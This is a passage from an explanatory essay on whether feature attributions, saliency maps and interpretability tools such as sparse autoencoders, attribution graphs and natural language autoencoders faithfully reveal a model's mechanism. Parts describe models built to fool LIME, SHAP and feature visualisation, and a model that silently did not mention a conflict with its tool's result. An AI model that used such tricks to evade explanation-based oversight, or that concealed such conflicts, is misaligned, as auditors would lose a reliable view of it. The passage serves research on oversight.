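The guarantor also gets 0.5. But removing either feature alone changes nothing, because the other is enough, so a score based on removal gives each 0. LIME gives each 0.33 if it halves a copy's weight for each feature it hides.

The whole model fits in one sentence, so hidden complexity doesn't explain these differences. The Shapley values divide the credit for the gap between this applicant's result and that of someone with neither savings nor a guarantor. The removal scores show what would happen if she lost one of the two. If she wants to know whether she can release her guarantor, she needs the removal score, because the Shapley value could mislead her into keeping a guarantor she doesn't need. The Shapley values also depend on the baseline, and both would be 0 if the bank compared her with someone who already had a guarantor.

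The scores also leave out how the model combines the features. A stricter bank might require both savings and a guarantor:

| Score for each feature | Either is enough | Both are required |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Removing that feature alone | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, with the weights above | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Two banks with very different rules have identical Shapley values. LIME and SHAP also use only inputs and outputs, so they give the same scores to any two networks that behave alike, even if their internal calculations differ. At best, they accurately describe a model's behaviour.

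### Randomising the network's weights

Nobody has a one-sentence description of what a real image network computes to check a heatmap against, so researchers have looked for tests that any informative method should pass. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working from the output layer down to the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. A heatmap that depends on what the network has learned should change.

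Randomizing the model's weights changed the heatmaps from gradients and Grad-CAM, but those from Guided Backpropagation stayed much the same even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients fell in between, with the outline of a bird still visible in its heatmap but the positive and negative scores scrambled. Some of the heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a network.

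In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. The network matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images but could only guess on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, so a person looking at the heatmap might have thought the network could recognise digits. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed both tests.

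In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) found a problem with the tests. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so even an untrained network's heatmap might reasonably highlight it. They joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one, so its heatmaps do depend on the weights in some tasks.

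Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise gets an excellent score on these checks, because two random patterns rarely resemble each other. Gradients in deep networks look like noise, which may be partly why they passed them. They also found that randomising one of a network's upper layers can leave its outputs largely intact, because some connections bypass that layer. In that case, a faithful heatmap should stay similar.

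Given these criticisms, passing the test is almost no evidence that a method is faithful to the model. Failing it is more informative if all the model's weights are random and the picture contains several objects the method could have highlighted.

### Deleting the pixels that supposedly mattered

Another approach is to delete the pixels with the highest scores and see how much worse the network does. But a picture full of blank pixels looks nothing like the ones the network learned from. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect. A network that was right about 76.7% of ordinary photographs fell to 0.5% when the researchers blanked out 90% of the pixels at random. A new network trained on photographs with the same share of pixels missing reached 63.5%. Most of the first drop therefore came from the strangeness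 of the pictures rather than from lost information.

A test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) deletes the pixels that a heatmap method scores highest from all the training and test images, then trains a new network. The experiments covered 18 methods and three sets of photographs, with five networks trained for each condition. Deleting the pixels that gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation ranked highest reduced the new network's accuracy less than deleting the same number at random. Two methods did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares many noisy heatmaps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which measures how much the noisy heatmaps vary.

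ROAR's weakness is that the new network may not work like the old one. The bank's model, for example, uses only postcodes. If someone deletes the postcodes and trains a new model to reproduce the original decisions, the new model can use income instead and still match 920 out of 1,000 of them. Under ROAR, postcodes would appear to have hardly mattered, even though the original model used nothing else.

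The shape of a heatmap can also affect its score. Song, Cha and Seo deleted half of each bird photograph in two ways (*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, 2023; a version appeared at a 2026 workshop). The retrained network was right 71% of the time when they deleted random pixels, but only 28% of the time when they deleted one random rectangle. Neither choice used information about the network, yet the rectangle would have looked like a much better explanation.

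Song and colleagues then blurred real heatmaps. Blurring cannot add information about a network, yet the average result improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that the two best methods they tested seemed to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' success may come from this bias.

No test has become a standard for checking the others. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation in an experiment with 166 participants. Guided Backpropagation did best on the mathematical measures, despite having failed the randomisation test, while Grad-CAM was best at helping people judge how well a classifier worked.

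### The dispute over attention weights

Language networks seemed to offer a more direct kind of heatmap. An attention layer gives each word i a weight αᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted sum Σ αᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the word. Researchers coloured each word by its weight to make a heatmap.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that they could often change a model's attention weights drastically with almost no effect on its prediction, and that the weights agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of feature importance. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each prediction, without showing that a trained model would ever produce the altered weights. They also argued that a second possible explanation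 does not make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter were right that the experiments didn't rule out every use of attention weights. But a weight is not a reliable measure of a word's importance, because the numbers representing the word may already include information from nearby words by the time they reach the attention layer. In "not good", for example, earlier layers may mix information from "not" into the numbers for "good", and the attention layer may then put nearly all its weight on "good". Large language models stack dozens of attention layers, which makes a single layer's weights even harder to interpret.

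### Models built to hide a bias

LIME and SHAP are also vulnerable to deliberate deception. When they change features independently, they can create applicants who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old who has spent 30 years with the same employer. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that used a biased rule for real people but switched to a harmless one when they detected these artificial cases. As a result, LIME and SHAP mostly described the harmless rule.

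A bank could hide its use of postcodes in the same way, though changing only the postcode on real files would still expose it if the changed files looked realistic. This deception matters most when the company supplying the explanation has something to hide, because an auditor who receives only the finished scores cannot tell which cases the explanation software tried.

### Why the methods disagree

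Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients. On a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same positions. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, was only 0.001.

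Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal according to one method and towards approval according to another. In a separate survey about conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or gave no way to choose between the explanations.

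Two conflicting sets of scores can both be correct, as with the bank that accepts either savings or a guarantor. But a person who receives only a list of scores rarely knows what they measure. Two methods can also agree because they share a mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that the scores are faithful to the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more. This may spare users some confusion, but somebody would still have to check whether the scores they agree on are right.

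### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which many people took as a sign of reliability.

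Completeness can mislead, even in a model whose only feature is income. Suppose the model outputs 0.2 for the baseline income of 20,000 and 0.7 for an applicant who earns 50,000. Completeness then requires income's feature score to be 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The model's output might rise steadily with income, so that a pay rise would help her, or it might peak at 45,000 and then fall, so that a pay rise would hurt her. Income's feature score is 0.5 in both cases, so she cannot tell from it which kind of model was used.

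The theorem extends this to models with many features and covers any two ways the output might respond to small changes in a feature, such as rising or falling. If someone looks only at the scores, their guaranteed chance of detecting one response is no higher than their worst-case chance of wrongly reporting it, so their guaranteed performance is no better than guessing.

The theorem's main assumptions are that the feature varies continuously, with some of the baseline data lying outside the range in question, and that the model belongs to a family flexible enough to include functions made of joined straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks do. The theorem does not apply to purely linear models, for which these scores are accurate. It also concerns the worst case, so it does not show whether the methods work on the networks people train in practice.

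Bilodeau and colleagues used networks trained on eight standard datasets to test whether explanation methods could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image result counts less against these methods than it might seem to, because the tests were about single pixels and people usually want to know about whole regions.

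Misreading feature scores has practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated entry criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on the trial's results. That doesn't follow, because a feature can have a Shapley value of zero and still change the model's output.

One recommendation is to ask a precise question and rerun the model until the answer is clear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the feature. Under the proposed formula, five random tries have a 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% chance of finding such an effect. Testing ten features together takes about 20,000 tries, so this approach soon requires a lot of computation.

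In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof of a second theorem, which shows that when features are closely correlated, no ranking of their importance can at once be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and free of ties. If one trained model relies more on income and another relies more on debt, any single ranking of those two features must be wrong for one of the models. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

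Each ranking may be correct for its own model, so this instability does not show that the scores are wrong. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting ties. This is sensible for someone studying which features help predict repayment, but less suitable for a refused applicant, who needs to know about the one model used to decide her application.

### Why agreement with radiologists is not enough

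In 2022 Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared heatmaps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of disease on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM came closest, but all seven methods located disease less accurately than other radiologists did. The result is useful to a hospital that wants software to point out where a disease is.

Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines measures how plausible the heatmaps are, not how faithful they are to the network. Suppose a network recognises a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful heatmap would highlight the tube and score badly against the outlines, while an unfaithful one could highlight the lung and score well. Colin, Fel and colleagues note in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that comparisons with human annotations assume that a network relies on the same features as people, which has turned out to be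 false. An overseer therefore can't tell from a poor match alone whether the heatmap or the network is at fault.

### The horse and the hospital markers

Heatmaps have nevertheless exposed faults. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that an image classifier had learned to recognise horses partly from a photographer's tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures in its training data. The heatmaps highlighted the tag in the corner instead of the horse. The researchers confirmed this by pasting the tag onto a photograph of a car, which the classifier then called a horse.

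In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined networks trained to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They found that heatmaps often highlighted text markers near the edge of the image, which differed between hospitals. The networks did much worse on X-rays from hospitals whose images they had not trained on, which also suggested that they had learned to recognise where an image came from.

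In both cases the shortcut was a small, visible object that any viewer could recognise as irrelevant. The heatmap gave the researchers something to test, and their confidence in the result came largely from checking it a second way.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether heatmaps work as well when nobody knows what to look for. They planted shortcuts in X-rays and dog photographs. For example, they trained networks to estimate children's stage of development from hand X-rays, and added a hospital's tag to the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. Other shortcuts were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on a shortcut only if adding it to other images changed the network's answer to the class linked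 with that shortcut more than 85% of the time.

The heatmaps could reveal the tag when the researchers knew about it and looked at images that contained it. They were much less useful for the blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight. On images without the shortcut, heatmaps from faulty and normal networks were too similar to tell apart reliably. Some methods also highlighted the shortcut even when a network did not rely on it. An edge detector would also highlight a printed tag, because the tag has sharp edges.

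Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people and found that the SmoothGrad heatmaps did not help those who had received no warning about possible shortcuts.

The heatmaps on images without the tag may be faithful even though they look similar, because a network cannot respond to a tag that isn't there. The problem for an overseer is finding images that have the tag. If 1% of X-rays carry it, a reviewer who looks at 50 randomly chosen heatmaps has only about a 40% chance of seeing a tagged one. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag, so the same reviewer would expect to see ten.

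*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It also notes that researchers have no generally accepted way to compare explanation methods, which makes it hard to tell which conclusion applies to a given product.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could make progress by testing heatmaps and scores on specific predictions. For a loan model with 50 features, an attribution method could pick the 20 pairs of features most worth changing, and an auditor could rerun the model with each pair changed to count how often the decision reverses. If the decision reverses more often than it does with 20 random pairs, the method has saved the auditor some work. The auditor can run this test on any model without knowing how it works, as long as the changed applications are realistic.

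For images, researchers could replace the highlighted object with a realistic background, then compare the effect on the model's output with that of removing another object of about the same size and shape. This matching would avoid the bias that Song and colleagues found. The comparison should also include an edge detector, since a method that does no better than an edge detector probably reveals nothing about the network.

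Testing whether heatmaps help people find unsuspected faults requires a different experiment. One team could train some sound networks and some faulty ones, including faults that are rare or hard to see. A second team, knowing nothing about the faults, would try to identify the faulty networks with heatmaps, while a third would use only the images and the networks' outputs. Researchers would have to report false alarms as well as successes. Planted shortcuts may be easier to find than those a network learns by itself, so researchers should repeat the test on networks that have failed in real hospitals, using heatmaps made before anyone knew the cause.

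A method that did well in all these tests would be a good guide to which parts of an input affect a decision, but an overseer might still not know how the network combines them. When the inputs are savings and a guarantor, four runs of the model are enough to find out whether the bank requires one or both. A photograph has far too many possible combinations of pixels to try, so finding out how a network combines them requires examining the network's internal calculations.

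## Whether readings of a network's internal activity show its mechanism

Researchers have four main ways of turning a network's activations into something people can read. They can generate images that strongly activate a single neuron, sort the activations into labelled concepts, trace how those concepts lead to an answer, or train a language model to describe the activations.

A reading of a network's internal activity can be wrong in two ways. The activations may not contain the information the reading describes, or they may contain it but the network may not use it. For example, a network that diagnoses chest scans might record the make of the scanner in its activations but base its diagnosis entirely on the lungs. A hospital that withdrew the network because it found the scanner's make in the activations would be making a mistake.

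### Pictures that excite a neuron

Feature visualisation, the oldest of the four methods, shows what a neuron in an image network responds to most strongly. It starts from random noise and changes the pixels a little at a time, always in the direction that raises the neuron's activation. If a(x) is the neuron's activation for an image x, the method looks for:

x* = the image x for which a(x) is highest

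The result is a synthetic picture. If it is full of feathery textures, a person will probably conclude that the neuron detects feathers.

But the picture shows only the input that activates the neuron most. Suppose two neurons both reach their highest activation, 1.0, for a dog in snow. The first gives 0.9 for a dog on grass and 0.1 for empty snow, while the second gives 0.1 for the dog on grass and 0.9 for empty snow. The picture would be the same for both, although the first mainly detects dogs and the second snow.

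Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved in *Don't trust your eyes* that even someone who knows a neuron's highest and lowest activations, and which images produce them, can't be guaranteed to predict whether a new image's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest. Guarantees exist only for very restricted functions, such as a straight line with a single input. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often such images mislead people in practice.

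The researchers examined the last layer of an ordinary image network, where each unit stands for a known class such as "cat". They fed the synthetic cat picture back into the network and compared its activations with those for real photographs. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic picture's activations were no more similar to those for real cats than to those for unrelated objects. The similarity to real cats rose only near the end. The network therefore processes the synthetic cat largely differently from real cats, so the picture is a poor guide to how it recognises real cats.

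A developer could also falsify the pictures that feature visualisation produces. Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to a network, whose detector told real photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. The altered unit still responded to feathers in real photographs, but during feature visualisation it behaved like a different unit, so its picture showed a doughnut. The researchers could also make units display the Mona Lisa. When they altered the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second technique, they made all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy.

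Few developers are likely to do this, but a regulator who inspects someone else's model can't rule it out. The researchers recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses about a network and other methods to confirm them. One alternative, the usual approach with language models, is to collect real inputs that activate a unit strongly. The network might actually receive inputs like these, but they still mostly show the unit's strongest responses, and developers can manipulate them too.

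### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to deal with superposition, the mixing of several concepts in each neuron. It is a small network that rewrites a list of activations x as a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, then tries to rebuild x from z. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies the method to a network trained on recordings of brain activity, gives the standard form. With the usual placing of the constants b, it is:

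z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights W and the constants b so that the rebuilt activations x̂ come close to the originals. To keep z sparse, some versions add a penalty for non-zero entries, and others keep only the k largest. Each entry of z is a candidate internal feature, a pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for a concept.

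Sparsity makes the result readable, but it is also an assumption about the network. For example, suppose a layer has two activations, 0.6 and 0.8, and an autoencoder has three available patterns: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations exactly from 0.6 of the first pattern and 0.8 of the second, or from the third alone. The sparsity penalty favors the third because it needs only one entry. But the next layer of the network may still use the two activations as separate pieces of information, and the autoencoder's loss does not measure how later layers use them.

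A person sees a label for each internal feature and some passages that activate it strongly. An autoencoder often has tens of thousands of features or more, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. They then score each label by giving a language model passages with some words marked and asking it to use the label to judge which markings correctly show where the feature activates.

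High scores on this test may reveal little about what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of check on sparse autoencoders that Adebayo and colleagues had used on heatmaps. They took open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. These networks could no longer predict text, but in many settings, especially in the larger models, the labels for their internal features scored about as well as those for the trained networks. The scores fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a word was given to the network as a new set of random numbers.

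A random network still turns the word "Paris" into the same starting numbers each time, and its layers may preserve enough of that pattern for an autoencoder to find it. The label "the word Paris" would then correctly describe the input, but not anything the network had learned to do with it.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they counted how many different words activated each feature. In the trained networks, later layers had features that responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts. In the random networks, most features stayed tied to one or a few words. Earlier researchers had also found that label scores could distinguish trained single-layer networks from random ones, and that autoencoders found much more structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones. So the result discredits the label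 score as proof of a learned mechanism, but it doesn't discredit every feature an autoencoder finds. Researchers who report such features should show what the same method finds in a random copy of the network.

Sparse autoencoders also leave out any of the network's activity that they fail to reconstruct, and they don't show how one internal feature leads to another. Attribution graphs are meant to show those connections.

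### Attribution graphs trace a substitute model

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead to one output, such as the word "Austin" after a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic's researchers build one. They train a substitute for part of the network and use it to trace these steps, because the original network's neurons are too hard to interpret.

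A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between words, and the other layers, called MLPs, process the information at each word. The substitute replaces the neurons of the MLP layers with internal features that are mostly inactive. If xˡ stands for the activations entering layer l, and yˡ for the output of the original MLP, the substitute computes:

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc xˡ)

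ŷˡ = the sum, over layer l and all earlier layers m, of W_dec(m→l) aᵐ

JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training makes each ŷˡ close to yˡ while keeping few features active. A feature can contribute to every later layer. This shortens the chains a person has to follow but gives the substitute a different structure from the original.

The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million internal features. The best substitute for a smaller, 18-layer research model was still far from a copy of the original, choosing the same next word on 50% of test prompts. The rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, because the researchers had left out easy prompts.

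For each prompt, the researchers then correct the substitute so that it matches the original exactly. They copy the original's attention patterns and add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. If a layer's true output is 10 and the features add up to 7, an error node supplies the missing 3. Because these corrections force the substitute to match the original on that prompt, the match isn't evidence that the two work the same way.

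The strength of an arrow in the graph is the activation of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the weight of the connection:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.8 to the same feature. They contribute 1.0 and 0.8. If an error node adds 0.4, a person reading the graph can explain 1.8 of the total 2.2 but can't interpret the remaining 0.4 or trace it further back.

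The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Software removes the less important ones, typically cutting the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reducing the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. That may still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram. The final diagram has therefore been simplified several times, in some cases according to the researchers' judgement.

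In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small part of the mechanism. An overseer investigating a particular failure has to study the prompt on which it occurred, and the method may not work on that prompt.

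The graph can fail to explain the other prompts for several reasons. Because it copies the attention patterns, it can't show why the model attended to one word and not another. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model in which year the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph attributed the answer B mostly to features marking the text that followed the letter B, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. When the model refused a garbled request for password-stealing software, nearly all the nodes on the request's words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had caused the refusal. Graphs also normally show only active features, so they can miss the cause when an answer depends on one feature having suppressed another, as it sometimes does.

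The features' labels may also be too broad. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, although many features seemed to mean "say 'during'". Each presumably stood for something narrower than its label.

Researchers outside Anthropic can now check graphs of this kind on open models. The *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) library finds circuits of internal features and lets people intervene on them. Its developers have tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

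### Descriptions in plain language

The newest method produces sentences. Anthropic published natural language autoencoders in May 2026, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how they work. Each one consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations at one word and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activations. If h is the original list of activations and z is the description, training minimises:

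L = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of all the activations. Always guessing the average would give an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstruction would give 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders reached an FVE of between 0.6 and 0.8.

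This formula gives the verbaliser a better score when its text helps the reconstructor, regardless of whether the text is true or what it means to a person. Suppose the verbaliser writes "a medieval king speaks" whenever a passage is about Korean history. The reconstructor will learn to turn that phrase into the activations for Korean history, and the score will be good even if no king speaks in any of the passages. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the FVE went up.

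Two measures keep the text readable. Before the main training, the researchers ask Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage, and they train both models on its summaries. During the main training, they penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. But the summaries are guesses, because Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the passage, not the activations.

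The researchers also checked the descriptions for hidden codes. When they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, the reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the information seems to lie mostly in the meaning of the text rather than in odd wording. That meaning could still be false, because an error such as the false king would remain after translation.

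The descriptions leave out whatever the reconstructor can't recover, and they don't show how the model computed anything. The verbaliser is as opaque as the model it describes. It may detect that a passage is about Korean history and add likely details from what it learned in training.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Some evidence suggests that the descriptions pick up things the model uses. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Their graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the second line with "habit".

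Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same couplet to Claude Opus 4.6, and the description at the line break also mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between the two to the model's activations only at the line break. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house".

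The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so a simpler possible explanation is that the edit just made the model more likely to write that word, without altering any plan.

A second experiment is harder to explain that way. The researchers asked for a random odd number but included an instruction showing that even numbers earned a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activations. The model gave odd numbers more often, and a random change to the activations had less effect. The edit didn't mention a particular number, which suggests the description had captured something about the reward that influenced the choice. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers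 couldn't reliably reproduce it on the public version of the model.

### An autoencoder that started from falsehoods

In August 2026 another group of researchers tested how much the descriptions depend on the guesses that training starts from. They used Anthropic's published code to train two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. One started from ordinary summaries by Claude, and the other from summaries in which Claude was told to make every statement about the passage false.

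After the full training, the autoencoder that had started from false statements reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal one. By the researchers' measure, 99.3% of its claims were implausible, meaning false about the passage. The normal one did better, but only 7.6% of its claims were plausible, down from 21% before the main training. Learning to reconstruct the activations had therefore made its descriptions less accurate.

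One reason may be that the reconstruction depends mostly on a small part of each description. Even when Claude tried to write falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's descriptions, which deals with that last word, reached 0.67. False claims may also have followed a pattern that the reconstructor could learn, as with the medieval king.

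The test also had an encouraging result. The researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every starting description, and training removed it within 100 steps. Because the sentence was always the same, it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training seems to remove useless statements, but it can keep a false one that helps the reconstructor.

The researchers tested one small, fairly old model, used 20,000 training documents compared with Anthropic's 100,000, and had a language model judge the claims. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. About 64% of its claims about a passage's theme were true, as were 28% of those naming a person or thing and 24% of those giving a specific detail. Yet its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either autoencoder in the August test. A high FVE is therefore no reason to believe a description.

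Even with Anthropic's figures, a description that named one theme and gave three details would be completely true less than 1% of the time if the errors were independent (0.64 × 0.24³ ≈ 0.009). They probably aren't independent, but most descriptions are still likely to contain mistakes.

In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description included the false claim that a passage contained the words "Wearing my white jacket". Researchers call such errors confabulations, which are confident false statements not intended to deceive. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming a finding with other methods before fully trusting it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. Deleting true claims also tended to harm the reconstruction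 more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

These rates all concern claims about the passage, which anyone can check by reading it. Overseers care more about claims about the model, such as that it suspects a test, and nobody knows how often those are true. The researchers checked them indirectly by rewriting the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real use. In every case, the share of responses whose descriptions mentioned a test fell or stayed the same, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. This supports using the descriptions to compare situations, but not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

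Checking the descriptions with another method can work well. In one case, a faulty calculator tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph also showed that features for an answer ending in 91 were active before the tool replied and influenced the output more than the tool's result did. The two methods make different kinds of mistakes, so their agreement is better evidence than a second description would have been.

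### What an intervention can prove

The main way to find out whether a network uses the information in its activations is to change them. In activation patching, researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations of one part. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that part's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part can affect which city it names.

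A description of a network's internal activity can't by itself show the network's mechanism. For example, the scanner's make might appear in every description of a diagnostic network's activations, but if replacing it with another make never changes the diagnosis, the hospital has much less reason to worry that the diagnosis depends on the make.

The trouble is that an intervention may create a route to the answer that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when researchers replace only one pattern in the activations. For a pattern v of length 1, the new activations are:

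new activations = act_B + (p_A − p_B) v

Here act_B is the list of activations for the second prompt, and p_A and p_B measure how strongly v is present for each prompt. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 2 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for the Colosseum, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for both, though a later layer would answer "Paris" if it ever became positive. A researcher tests the pattern that combines them equally, v = (1, 1)/√2:

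| | First activation | Second activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 2 | 0 | Paris |
| Colosseum | 0 | 0 | Rome |
| Colosseum after the change | 1 | 1 | Paris |

The model gets the city from somewhere other than this pattern, even though the intervention appears to show that the pattern stores it. The first activation differs between the two ordinary prompts, but no later part of the model uses it. The second has no effect on either prompt. The intervention used the difference in the first activation to switch on the second.

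Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in real language models. They studied a task where the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. In a layer that earlier research had shown to contribute almost nothing to the answer, they found a pattern that seemed to control it. They argue that such patterns are probably common. The effect may explain why engineers can sometimes edit a fact by changing weights in a part of the network where the fact isn't stored.

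The technique's critics don't reject it. In the same task, they found a second pattern where earlier work had located the information, and further experiments confirmed that the model used this pattern. Defenders of the technique replied that a pattern that predicts and controls a model's output is useful even if the model normally works another way. That is a good reply for an engineer who only wants to change the output, but it doesn't help an investigator who has to say why the model produced a particular answer.

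An intervention with no effect can also mislead, because when researchers switch off one part of a language model, another part that is normally inactive sometimes takes over. The same happens with the bank that accepts either savings or a guarantor, where removing one changes nothing. In the Dallas example, the graph showed a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" as well as the two-step route through "Texas". Replacing Texas with California changed the answer to Sacramento, so the two-step route matters, but the experiment doesn't show that it is the only route.

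When Ameisen and colleagues tested attribution graphs with interventions, they usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. This is a further weakness because it makes a graph easier to confirm. More systematic checks gave mixed results. The influence that the graphs predicted between pairs of features had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature. One layer after a change, the effects in the substitute model were fairly similar to those in the original model, but the differences grew with each further layer. The graphs are therefore more reliable about single steps than about long chains.

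### Many circuits for one behaviour

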